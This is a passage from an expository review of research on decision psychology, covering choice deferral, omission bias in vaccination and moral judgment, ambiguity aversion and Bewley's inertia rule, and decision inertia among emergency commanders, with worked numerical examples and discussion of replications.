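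In five studies, reported in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure reduced deferral when the options involved high conflict but not when conflict was low. They suggest that people in a hurry use simpler rules, such as picking whichever option is best on one important feature. Such a rule doesn't require people to weigh one feature against another, so the conflict no longer stops them from choosing. The finding assumes that the high-conflict options did produce conflict, and it needs the same kind of large replication as the original effects.

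A more ordinary cause of deferral is poor options. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) reports that Tversky and Shafir found more deferral between two poor options than between two good ones, and that several later studies agree. Value maximization also predicts this, since someone who sees two dull movies has good reason to wait for a better one.

In *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral*, Su, Leng and Shenhav (2023) found that people put off choices even when they had to return to them later. They gave 56 people 80 or 100 sets of products and let them choose from each set now or later. Forty-five people deferred at least some choices, about 20 percent on average. The best predictor of deferral was a low average value of the products in a set, based on each person's own earlier ratings. People also deferred more when the products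 were close in value, which gives Dhar's idea some support, but this predicted deferral less well.

### Deferral as running out of time

Bhatia and Mullett try to explain most of these findings with a single mechanism. They add a time limit to a common type of model in which a person gradually gathers evidence about the options and chooses once the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. If no option has reached the threshold when time runs out, the person defers.

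Suppose, for example, that the evidence starts at zero and each step moves it up by 1, toward option A, or down by 1, toward option B. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches +2, chooses B if it reaches −2, and defers if it reaches neither within four steps. Let $p$ be the chance that a step favors A.

After two steps, the evidence has either reached a threshold, because both steps went the same way, or returned to zero, because they went opposite ways. The chance of returning to zero is $2p(1-p)$. The person defers only if this happens twice in a row:

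$$P(\text{defer}) = [2p(1-p)]^2$$

| Chance that a step favors A | Choose A | Choose B | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 84.5% | 5.3% | 10.2% |

People defer a quarter of the time when the evidence is balanced, but only about a tenth when it mostly favors one option, because they then usually reach the threshold for choosing in time. Dhar reported this difference between choices with two good options and choices with a good option and a bad one.

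The example tracks only the balance between A and B, so it can't explain why two poor options lead to more deferral than two good ones. In the full model, each option gains support separately, and poor options gain it more slowly, so time is more likely to run out before one is chosen. Bhatia and Mullett use this model to reproduce eight findings from earlier experiments, including that people defer more when the options share their good features and differ in their bad ones. A simpler version reproduces four of the eight.

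The researchers also tested the model on deferral, which it wasn't built to explain. Suzanne (2016), in a blog post at the University of Nottingham, describes the experiment, in which people sometimes had to choose between movies and sometimes could defer. They deferred more often when the model predicted that evidence would build up slowly and the decision would take longer.

The model can also fit the effects of importance and time pressure, but perhaps too easily. If people want stronger evidence before making an important choice, the thresholds move further apart. Moving them to +3 and −3 in the example raises deferral with balanced evidence from 25 to 75 percent, which fits the results of Krijnen and colleagues. But a comment in Penn Arts & Sciences' *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* suggests that people may also spend longer on a choice when it matters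 or when it is the only one they have to make, and in the model a later time limit reduces deferral. Under time pressure, cutting the limit to two steps doubles deferral to 50 percent, while lowering the thresholds to +1 and −1 eliminates it. Unless researchers measure the limit and the thresholds separately, the model can fit either a rise or a fall in deferral.

The failed replications weaken the case for the model, because some of the eight findings it reproduces are now in doubt. Evangelidis and colleagues retested one of them, the comparison with an option that is better in every respect, and Dhar's result for options close in value rests on similar experiments. Others of the eight come from a 2003 paper by Dhar and Itamar Simonson on how the chance to defer changes which options people pick. They reported, for example, that when people can defer, an option with average scores on everything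 loses more buyers than one that is excellent in one respect. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications of that work, which supported only some of its hypotheses. Across the nine, the chance to defer did not consistently reduce the share of people choosing any particular kind of option.

The model could still be right if people's time limits are usually long. With ten steps instead of four, deferral in the example is about 3 percent when the evidence is balanced and well under 1 percent when it favors one option, so conflict makes little difference to deferral. But a third or more of participants in Tversky and Shafir's and Dhar's experiments deferred even with a single good option, so most of that deferral must have another cause.

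Su and colleagues propose that people judge whether the set of options as a whole is good enough and choose to defer if it isn't. If people instead defer because they run out of time, they should take longer to defer poor sets than good ones. Su and colleagues' model predicts the opposite, and they found that people who were willing to defer did so faster for poor sets. The study was small and only 17 people deferred often, but it tests the time limit more directly than the conflict experiments do. The extra time didn't seem to help, since people were less likely to pick the product they had originally rated highest when they returned to a choice they had put off.

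## Do people prefer harm from inaction to harm from action?

Many people judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and researchers found the same result when they repeated the original study. Some people will also accept a greater harm to avoid causing a smaller one themselves. It is less certain how many would do this, and the estimate from the best-known experiment is probably too high.

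### The vaccination experiment

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron ran that experiment in 1990. They asked participants the vaccine question described earlier: if flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children, what is the highest death rate from the vaccine they would accept for their own child?

*Nonconsequentialist decisions* (Baron, 1994) reports that most participants set the highest vaccine risk they would accept well below 9. Their average was about 5, half the risk from the flu, and Baron and Ritov add that some people would accept no vaccine risk at all. The others would accept a vaccine about as dangerous as the flu, so they showed little or no bias.

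Someone who would accept at most 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children would reject a vaccine that kills 6. Among a million children facing these risks, that choice would mean 1,000 deaths from flu instead of 600 from the vaccine. Participants were also reluctant when they imagined themselves as policy makers deciding for large numbers of children, so the reluctance doesn't depend on a parent's feelings about one child.

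In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron 2012, a reprint of the 1990 paper), some participants explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine, but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from the flu. Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. It grew when some children were at special risk from the vaccine and no test could identify them.

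In a later study, Baron gave participants a version of the Golden Rule, in which a parent should choose the option with the lower risk of death because a child who wants to live would want that. This argument removed most of the bias, which suggests that many reluctant participants were not defending a settled moral principle. However, having just read an argument for one answer, some may have given it because they thought the researcher expected it.

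Some evidence links the hypothetical answers to real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Baron reports that mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the combined vaccine that protects against whooping cough. But existing distrust of that vaccine may also lead a mother to give a low answer about an imaginary one, and the magazine's subscribers are probably not typical parents.

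### From blame to choice

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge people who wanted to cause harm. One story was the tennis player and the salad dressing, and in another, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver and either lies to the police or says nothing, so the innocent driver is fined. The students saw the different endings side by side and explained their ratings in writing. In the tennis story, 65 percent rated the omission less immoral than the action, and in the witness story 68 percent did. Only one student rated the omission more immoral, in the tennis story.

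People might judge action more harshly because they assume that someone who acts wants the harm more. To rule this out, Spranca and colleagues wrote endings in which the tennis player is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it unprompted. Of the 33 students who agreed that the intention was the same in both endings, 10 (about 30 percent, less than half the earlier share) still thought recommending the dressing was worse, and none thought silence was worse. Differences in assumed intention may explain part of this drop, but the researchers had also changed the way they asked the question and no longer told students how the match ended.

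A further experiment moved from blame to decisions. Forty-eight people rated treatment options for an infection that could cause permanent brain damage. In some cases treatment reduced the risk from 20 to 15 percent, and in others it raised the risk from 15 to 20 percent. These are the average ratings people gave when they imagined being the doctor, on a scale from −100 for the worst possible decision to 100 for the best:

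| Option | 15% risk of brain damage | 20% risk of brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 63 | −38 |
| Treat | 53 | −52 |

People rated doing nothing somewhat higher than treatment at each level of risk, but this difference was only 10 to 14 points, while changing the level of risk moved ratings by about 100. When treatment was safer, people still rated doing nothing higher in 13 percent of comparisons. When treatment was more dangerous, they rated treatment higher in only 2 percent. Carelessness probably explains much of the 2 percent, and therefore some of the 13 percent.

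Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 American adults in a preregistered experiment. Each person saw only one ending of each story, so nobody could directly compare an act with an omission. People still rated harm by action as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.45 to 0.47), and assigned more responsibility to the person who acted. But they also saw the acts as more intentional, which the original design had tried to prevent. The replication shows that people condemn harmful acts more when they have to guess at intentions, as in ordinary judgments, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so if they knew the intentions were identical.

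### Did the vaccination question exaggerate the bias?

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argue that earlier research had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults vaccination decisions in which the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, so a general preference for inaction should have been easy to see. A clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate.

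Connolly and Reb ran two more experiments on the measures from earlier research and concluded that those measures could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they did not. One problem is that people answering the 1990 question must trade one small probability against another, which is harder than saying yes or no to a particular vaccine. Jamison and colleagues also mention the objection that some people refuse on principle to consider any option that might kill a child.

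Errors on this question also tend to fall in one direction. An answer above 10 would mean accepting a vaccine more dangerous than the flu, so people who are confused or careless will mostly give answers below 10. A researcher would count them as biased, even if they would accept a safe vaccine at the clinic.

In their 2004 reply, Baron and Ritov reported new data that showed omission bias, using methods they considered appropriate. They also found that people differed widely and that some showed action bias. They argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority show it. This is a fair point about vaccination, since outbreaks can start among small groups of unvaccinated children, but it is a weaker claim than the 1990 results seemed to support.

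The two sets of findings can both be right. If 70 percent of parents accept a vaccine as risky as the disease, the other 30 percent might include many who would also refuse a much safer one. Or they might have refused only because the risks were equal, and would accept the vaccine if it were slightly safer. A question about equal risks can't distinguish these cases. A better test would offer parents a vaccine that is clearly safer than the disease and ask them to accept or refuse it. The treatment ratings collected by Spranca and colleagues are close to such a test, and they suggest that only a fairly small minority prefers a greater harm from inaction to a smaller harm from action.

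### The average effect

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in a preregistered meta-analysis. On average, people treated harm by action as worse than harm by omission by 0.45 standard deviations (*g*). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging the act would be harsher than one judging the omission about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, or about 54 to 71 percent, so the true average effect could be slight or substantial.

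The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. The average of 0.45 combines the two, so it probably overstates how strongly people prefer inaction when they make the choice themselves.

Some tests for publication bias suggested that weak or null findings were missing, but the effect survived most corrections. The dispute over nudges showed how much an estimate can depend on the choice of correction, and 21 samples are not many for such tests. There were also too few samples to settle which circumstances make omission bias larger. After an adjustment for the small number of studies, its size seemed to depend on whether the person had a duty to act and whether people were deciding for themselves or for others, but other analyses gave different results.

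### Why harmful acts seem worse

Many participants said omissions don't really cause the harm. In the tennis story, 26 students condemned the act more and answered the questions about causation clearly. Of these, 22 said that the player caused more of the outcome by acting and that this justified their rating. Spranca and colleagues object that in both cases the opponent would have avoided the stomach ache if the player had behaved differently. Baron and Ritov's 2004 data suggest that people respond mainly to whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less to whether the person moved or kept still.

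The preference for harm from inaction may come from the sensible rule of judging harmful actions more harshly than failures to prevent harm. In everyday life, people who cause harm by acting usually intend it more than people who fail to prevent it, who may not even have noticed the danger. Spranca and colleagues argue that people keep applying the rule when intentions are the same. They add that the rule is convenient, because people who feel responsible only for what they do can ignore much of the harm they could prevent.

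Expecting blame gives people another reason to choose inaction. Studies have found that people condemn someone who poisons a victim more than someone who withholds the antidote. *The omission strategy* proposes that this difference in blame is why people choose omissions. If so, the preference should weaken when nobody else can find out what they did. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. The researchers point to the guilt these parents expect to feel if a vaccinated child suffers side effects.

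People who expect more blame for acting are often right, even when money is at stake. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment, norms, and judged causality*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had 580 people play a repeated game in groups of five. In one version, a player could gain 40 units by taking 120 from a victim, and two others could pay a total of 40 to restore the victim's money. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines for all three, which took effect if the victim agreed. A substantial minority preferred to punish the player who took the money.

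In a second version, the harm required two people to act and only one to refuse to repair it. Punishing that refusal would have protected the group more efficiently, but people still tended to punish the acts more, shifting only modestly toward punishing the omission. Many players punished both, especially those who considered this equally fair. Blaming action more than omission is common but far from universal.

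Loss aversion could also produce the vaccination answers. Suppose a parent counts deaths from the vaccine as losses and prevented flu deaths as gains, and gives each loss $\lambda$ times the weight of a gain. The parent will accept a vaccine that kills $v$ in 10,000 only if

$$\lambda v < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad v < \frac{10}{\lambda}.$$

If losses count double, the limit is 5, which matches the average among reluctant participants. This account also explains why the reluctance fell when the same children would have died anyway, since people may then have stopped treating the two kinds of death separately. However, as Baron and Ritov noted in 1994, it can't explain why some people accept no risk at all, unless they give prevented deaths no weight.

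### Does doing nothing reduce regret?

The best-known explanation is norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. Under this theory, people react more strongly to an outcome when its cause seems abnormal. Acting usually seems less normal than doing nothing, and people find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than having done something they didn't. A parent whose child dies from a vaccine can therefore easily picture the day without the injection, while a parent whose unvaccinated child dies from the flu has to picture an extra trip to the clinic. The first parent should feel more regret, and people who foresee this may decide not to act.

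Baron and Ritov tested the first part of this account by asking 62 students which of two investors with identical profits or losses would feel better. One had switched shares, and the other had considered switching but kept the old ones. When each investor would have done better with the other shares, 68 percent chose the investor who had kept the old shares and about 30 percent chose the one who had switched. When each would have done worse with the other shares, more students chose the investor who had switched, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Norm theory predicts this pattern because it holds that acting makes good results more pleasant and bad results more painful.

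Regret also depends on finding out what would have happened. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked people about a decision to change a production process. People judged changing it more favorably than leaving it alone when the decision maker didn't know the outcome or knew only that things had improved. They judged changing it less favorably once the decision maker learned that the other option would have improved things even more. In a vaccination problem, people accepted less vaccine risk when the decision maker would learn the outcome.

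These results support regret as a cause, but regret doesn't always favor inaction. Connolly and Reb found that people chose whichever option they expected to regret less, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. A parent who has seen a child seriously ill with the flu, for example, may find it much easier to imagine regretting a missed vaccine. In two follow-up studies, few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

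What people consider normal could explain some of these differences. In most communities vaccinating a child is normal, so refusing might feel unusual even though it requires no action. Prentice and Koehler, in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, found a bias toward normal behavior and suggested that researchers had sometimes mistaken it for omission bias. Baron and Ritov also found a normality bias in their 2004 data, but it was small and could not explain the omission bias.

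The replication by Jamison and colleagues further complicates the regret account, because people expected the tennis player and the witness to feel slightly more regret after doing nothing than after acting. But both characters wanted the harm, and people who saw more intention in the behavior expected less regret. Someone who deliberately lies to the police may seem less likely to feel sorry, so we can learn little from this result about a parent trying to protect a child.

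*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig, 2023) combined 59 effects from 13 papers to test whether people regret less when they avoid a decision. It covered five kinds of avoidance: keeping the status quo, not acting, inaction inertia, delegation and deferral. Overall, avoidance went with slightly less regret (*g* = −0.23), but the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Only keeping the status quo reliably reduced regret (*g* = −0.45). The evidence on not acting was unclear.

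This fits poorly with the idea that people prefer omissions because they are easier to live with. Ritov and Baron's 1992 experiments suggested that status quo bias was largely omission bias, so we would expect inaction to reduce regret at least as reliably as keeping the status quo does. The meta-analysis doesn't rule out that possibility, because its 59 effects are spread over five kinds of avoidance, with few for each. The theory also concerns the regret people expect, which may differ from what they later feel. For example, a person might refuse a vaccine to avoid regret and then feel just as much of it.

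Han and colleagues found one circumstance that reliably changed the result. When the same choice had already turned out badly, people who avoided the decision felt more regret than those who acted. A parent who skipped the vaccine last winter and whose child fell ill would probably feel more regret after skipping it again than a parent who tried the vaccine this time.

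## Do people hold back more when a decision is unfamiliar to them?

Sometimes they do, but hardly any experiment has tested this directly. A direct test would randomly assign people to a familiar or an unfamiliar version of the same decision, then count how many postponed it or kept what they had. Researchers who study deferral usually avoid unfamiliar choices. Dhar, for example, used only product types that students knew reasonably well, because people can't meaningfully judge products they know nothing about.

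Most of the available evidence is about conditions that tend to come with unfamiliarity. Someone choosing a first pension plan may not know what they want from it or how likely different outcomes are, and may feel less informed than a colleague. Researchers have studied each of these conditions separately, and not all of them make people more cautious.

### Practice and experience

Dhar's experiment on practice comes fairly close to a direct test. It began with 190 students looking over five models of each product. Half of them then put prices on single features, such as how many extra dollars they would pay for one more outgoing message on an answering machine. Everyone then saw two models and could pick one or keep looking. Another 160 students did the same with a pair in which one model was clearly better. These are the percentages who kept looking:

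| Product | Close pair, no practice | Close pair, practice | Clear winner, no practice | Clear winner, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering machine | 32 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Cordless phone | 32 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Binoculars | 58 | 42 | 24 | 20 |
| Personal computer | 56 | 38 | 24 | 18 |

Practice lowered deferral by 15 points on average when the models were close. When one was clearly better, practice changed deferral by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. So practice seems to help people who don't know which option they prefer, without making them more eager to buy in general. Dhar's test seems to have the same weakness as the one in the first study, but even if each student's four answers carried no more information than one, the 15-point drop would still be barely significant. The 40 replications that cast doubt on Dhar's other results did not include this experiment.

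Students who rated every feature before choosing deferred more, so spending longer with the options isn't enough to reduce deferral. When you rate a computer's features, you learn that you like a fast computer and a cheap one, but you don't learn how much money you would give up for speed, as you would if you priced them. Reading a lot about an unfamiliar decision could therefore make someone more hesitant, unless it also helps them weigh one advantage against another.

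Su and colleagues found that people deferred less as the experiment went on, perhaps because they were getting used to the task. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found no such decline. They showed people 26 different sets drawn from the same five headsets and let some participants answer "I'm not choosing now" at a small cost. The odds of deferring barely changed from one set to the next, though over the whole sequence the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 30 percent to a rise of about 15 percent.

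If people become more willing to choose as they get to know the products, the decline should have been easier to see with the headsets, where the same five kept coming back, than in Su and colleagues' study, which drew its sets from 210 products. People in that study may have got bored and wanted to finish.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues found signs of learning among people who had to choose every time. The odds that one of their choices contradicted the others fell by about 5 percent with each new set of options. People who were free to defer showed no clear improvement, although the difference between the two groups just missed statistical significance. People may learn what they want by choosing, and if so, repeatedly putting off an unfamiliar decision would delay that learning.

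Experience outside the laboratory points the same way. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) cites studies by John List from 2003 and 2004 in which professional traders were less prone to status quo bias. Trading may have taught them to part with things, but people who hate parting with what they own probably don't become traders. Experience can also increase status quo bias by giving people an existing choice to keep, as Blue Cross was for long-standing employees at Harvard.

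### Missing information and feeling ignorant

People can become more reluctant to act when they lack information about the danger of acting. In Ritov and Baron's vaccine study, people were more reluctant to vaccinate when there was a risk group whose members could not be identified, even though the vaccine's overall death rate stayed the same.

Suppose a vaccine kills 5 in 10,000 children, all of them among the 1 percent who have a hidden weakness. Within that group the risk is 500 in 10,000. If a parent can't find out whether their child belongs to the group, the child's risk is 0.01 × 500, or 5 in 10,000, the same as if the group did not exist. The participants' reluctance didn't come just from assuming that their own child was in the group, and a risk group for the *disease* had no effect on it.

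That last result matters for unfamiliar decisions because it suggests that people don't dislike missing information as such. If they did, not knowing who was vulnerable to the disease should have changed their answers too. Ritov and Baron suggest that people have a sensible habit of finding out what they can before they act, and that they follow it even when there is nothing to find out. The habit gives them a reason to delay acting but no reason to worry about doing nothing.

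Economists usually study missing information with gambles. In the standard experiment, which goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, people choose to draw a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from one with an unknown mix, and they win if they guess its color. Most choose the known mix, even though they can bet on either color and have no reason to think the unknown urn is worse. This preference is called ambiguity aversion.

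Whether people hold back seems to depend heavily on comparison. *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) reports that people avoid a vague bet when they can compare it with a clearer one, or themselves with someone who knows more. When people evaluated only one bet, the aversion seemed to disappear. A first-time investor might thus be willing to buy a fund until they compare themselves with an expert. *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (Roca, Hogarth and Maule) describes a finding by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky that people may even prefer unknown odds on a subject they feel they know well.

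More recent work suggests that unknown odds don't make most people's choices less consistent. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyzed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. People knew that one state had a probability of one-third, but not how the other two shared the remaining two-thirds. In a matching experiment, people knew that all three states were equally likely. Choices were about equally consistent in the two experiments.

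On average, people were mildly averse to ambiguity, but individuals differed. A model of ambiguity attitudes better explained the choices of 43 percent, while 45 percent were closer to treating the unknown states as equally likely. Participants couldn't defer or keep an existing portfolio, so these experiments don't measure holding back, but they make it less plausible that people freeze whenever they don't know the odds.

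### Bewley's inertia rule

A different explanation starts from the idea that some people can't rank the options at all. Standard theory assumes complete preferences, which means that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with incomplete preferences may be unable to say any of these things. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for such a person. They consider a whole set of probabilities $P$ instead of a single best guess, and give up the current option $q$ for an alternative $a$ only if $a$ is better on average under every one of them:

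$$E_p[a] > E_p[q] \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P.$$

Suppose a farmer's usual wheat earns $100 an acre. A new variety earns $180 if it suits the soil and $60 if it doesn't. If $p$ is the chance that it suits the soil, the new variety earns $60 + 120p$ dollars on average, which beats the usual wheat when $p$ is above one-third. The farmer has never grown it and thinks $p$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.6.

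| Chance that the new variety suits the soil | Usual wheat | New variety, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $100 | $90 |
| 0.6 | $100 | $132 |

Under Bewley's rule, the farmer keeps the usual wheat because the new variety does worse at the low end of the range. But a farmer who inherited a farm already planted with the new variety would keep that, because the usual wheat does worse at the high end. A subsidy of $5 an acre for the new variety wouldn't change either decision, but a farmer who was indifferent between the two would plant the new variety to get it.

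Loss aversion also predicts that both farmers keep planting what they plant now. The accounts differ on what happens when the farmer learns more. If neighbors' harvests narrow the range of probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.5, the new variety earns at least $108 on average, and under Bewley's rule the farmer switches. The rule therefore predicts more inertia in unfamiliar decisions if unfamiliarity means that people consider a wider range of probabilities plausible. It doesn't predict extra inertia on a first visit to a roulette table, where the odds are known.

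### Can people really fail to rank two options?

This is hard to show, because a person who can't rank two options and a person who is indifferent may do the same thing. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, addressed this by having people make 21 related choices. In each, people could bet for a €15 prize on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls or one with a known mix. The known mix changed across the choices from all red to all black, in steps of five balls. People could also say they were indifferent, in which case chance picked the urn.

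Someone who thinks the unknown urn offers a 45 percent chance of winning can be indifferent in only one choice, when the known urn also offers 45 percent. But if someone thinks the chance could be anywhere from 33 to 47 percent, they have no clear favorite when the known urn offers 35, 40 or 45 percent, and may leave all three choices to chance. In the experiment, 48 percent of people left at least two choices to chance. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, only about 10 percent of people did this, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

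Cettolin and Riedl also raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. For a person who cares only about average winnings, this should move the undecided range from 33–47 percent to about 44–63 percent. People did leave more choices to chance when the known urn offered 55 or 60 percent. The samples were small, with 35 to 40 people in each experiment after they excluded those who had made plainly inferior choices, though including everyone gave similar results.

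Some people may leave choices to chance because they like to, perhaps to hedge. The published version, Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, adds an experiment designed to separate these people from those who can't rank the options. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarize it, about half of the people who repeatedly left choices to chance always refused to pay a small amount to do so, and about a third always paid. Refusing fits incomplete preferences, since someone who wanted the coin toss should be willing to pay something for it. If half of all participants repeatedly leave choices to chance, perhaps a quarter can't rank the options.

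In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) reach a similar view with a stricter test. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, they could state a range of winning chances for a lottery within which they were content to let chance choose between the lottery and the bet. They could also let chance choose between the two bets. A person who gives a range of 45 to 55 percent for both shapes and then tosses a coin between the two bets contradicts a very broad class of models in which people can rank all their options.

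Many choices were consistent with a single probability. Those that weren't often couldn't be reconciled with any of these models, and people tended to take longer over them, which suggests they were thinking about their answers. But shapes are familiar to everyone. People were unsure because the areas were hard to compare by eye, so incomplete preferences can't be treated as a sign that a decision is unfamiliar.

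Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked for evidence of incomplete preferences in people's decisions to defer. About a third of the people who were free to put off choosing a headset did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the sets of headsets they saw. One participant chose one headset from one set and a different headset from another, but deferred when a set included both. A model with incomplete preferences explains this, because in that model a person chooses only when one option beats all the rest. It fit 81 percent of deferrers better than the standard model did.

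That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. The standard model treats every deferral as an error, so almost any model that allows deferral has an advantage over it, and the incomplete-preference model fit only 30 percent of deferrers perfectly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also excluded 58 people who had deferred when only one headset was on offer. These people can't have been undecided between headsets, but they may have wanted to try the product first, which the first experiment let participants do before their final choice.

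There was also some evidence that forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Among people who could defer, 71 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose every time. But people who choose less often have fewer chances to contradict themselves, and after Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 14 points to about 4. Halevy and colleagues add that people may defer to keep their options open or to think longer, neither of which requires incomplete preferences.

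### Keeping an option with unknown odds

Even if people can't rank two options, they could toss a coin or pick one at random. Bewley's rule makes the further claim that they stay where they are, and this means they should sometimes hold on to the option they know *less* about. Roca and colleagues found that they do. In their first experiment, students chose between an urn with a known mix and one with an unknown mix, or started with a ticket for the unknown urn and could swap it. Two further experiments offered a chance of real payment and used either gambles or investments. The table gives the percentage of decisions in favor of the unknown odds:

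| Experiment | No ticket at the start | Given a ticket | More involved in getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined £10 prize | 39 | 59 | 75 |
| Gambles, real payment | 43 | 52 | 71 |
| Investments, real payment | 35 | 47 | 59 |

The students who were "more involved" had either named their winning color before hearing about the swap or picked their own ticket from three ambiguous gambles. With real payment, simply being given a ticket made no reliable difference, so the effect may depend on some sense of having chosen. Roca and colleagues ran each condition in a separate session, so anything peculiar to one session could have influenced the results. But the pattern is the same in all three experiments. It is also the opposite of what we would expect from felt ignorance, because the students could compare their ticket directly with a clearer alternative and many still kept it.

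Maltz and Romagnoli tested the inertia rule more fully. They asked 143 students to compare one gamble, which paid $10 or $4, with 15 alternatives. The students then received that gamble and decided 15 more times whether to swap it. For one group both sides had known odds, for another both had unknown odds, and for the remaining two groups only one side was unknown. Owning the gamble made people choose it more often by this many percentage points:

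| Odds of the gamble they owned | Alternatives with known odds | Alternatives with unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 | 12 |
| Unknown | 10 | 1 |

The 4 and the 1 could both be due to chance. Loss aversion predicts a bias in all four cases, and Bewley's rule predicts one whenever any odds are unknown. Neither explains why the bias disappeared when all the odds were unknown, since a natural version of Bewley's rule predicts the strongest bias there. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that people keep what they have when the alternative is a different kind of thing and therefore hard to compare with it.

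Each group had only 31 to 43 students, so the differences between individual groups are imprecise. If the pattern holds, how much people hold back depends heavily on which part of a decision is unfamiliar. Patients with a doctor they know would be slow to move to one they know nothing about. But if a clinic assigned a newcomer to the city to one of two equally unknown doctors, the newcomer would have no special tendency to stay with that doctor.

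### Trying something new

In all these gambling experiments, people found out what they had won only after making all their choices. They couldn't try an unfamiliar option and learn from the result before choosing again, as people often can with a new restaurant or route to work.

That possibility can reverse what Bewley's rule recommends. Suppose the farmer has two seasons instead of one, will know after the first harvest whether the new variety suits the soil, and can go back to the usual wheat for free. At the most pessimistic chance, 0.25, a trial earns $90 on average in the first season. In the second, the farmer keeps the new variety if it worked and otherwise returns to wheat:

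$$0.25 \times 180 + 0.75 \times 100 = 120.$$

The trial therefore earns $210 an acre over the two seasons at the lowest chance of success the farmer takes seriously, and more at any higher chance, compared with $200 from staying with wheat. So a cautious farmer who refuses to switch when there is only one season should switch when there are two. Reluctance to take a one-off gamble is thus poor evidence of how people treat an unfamiliar option that they can try cheaply and give up.

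## What do people do when a situation is new to everyone?

When a situation is new to everyone, people sometimes stall, but they also act in haste and copy each other. The evidence from the first months of COVID-19 points mostly to copying. None of this evidence comes from an experiment on unprecedented decisions. An experiment needs many people to face the same decision and a researcher who understands it well enough to write it down. Patt and Zeckhauser point out in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment* that some of the gravest environmental choices, such as those about the ozone layer or the global climate, have no precedents and allow only one try.

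Researchers study these decisions through real emergencies, simulations and history. People who have led the response to an emergency can describe decisions with lives at stake, but they tell the story knowing how it ended. Simulations let researchers watch people make decisions and give several teams the same problem, but the participants know that no lives are at stake. History includes decisions that really were unprecedented, but each happened only once, so it's hard to tell why people chose as they did.

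### Commanders who keep deliberating

In 2017, a fire engulfed Grenfell Tower, a 24-story London apartment block, in less than four hours and killed 72 people. According to the University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019), the people in charge took too long to realize that the fire was out of control and to tell residents to get out. Officials also delayed the order to evacuate Paradise, California, during a 2018 wildfire. Not all of this delay was indecision, because someone who hasn't realized that a fire is out of control has no reason to change the plan, and that mistake is much easier to see afterward.

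The review *Decision inertia in critical incidents* describes people who see the problem but can't settle on a response. They assess the situation, think of options, evaluate them and start again, although they have no useful new information. If they continue until the chance to act has passed, this is called decision inertia.

Decision inertia differs from the deferral in the shopping experiments. A shopper who puts off buying a laptop can stop thinking about it, but commanders know that the incident will get worse if they don't decide, so they deliberate harder. Power and Alison (2017), in *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, therefore treat the two as separate, though both would look like inaction to an observer.

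*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) links the problem to choices between "least worst" outcomes, where every option is bad. A fire commander might have to choose between sending a crew into a building that could collapse and leaving people trapped inside. Shoppers also defer more when the options are poor, but they can hope to find something better elsewhere. A commander who rejects both options has no better one to turn to, and usually has less time left.

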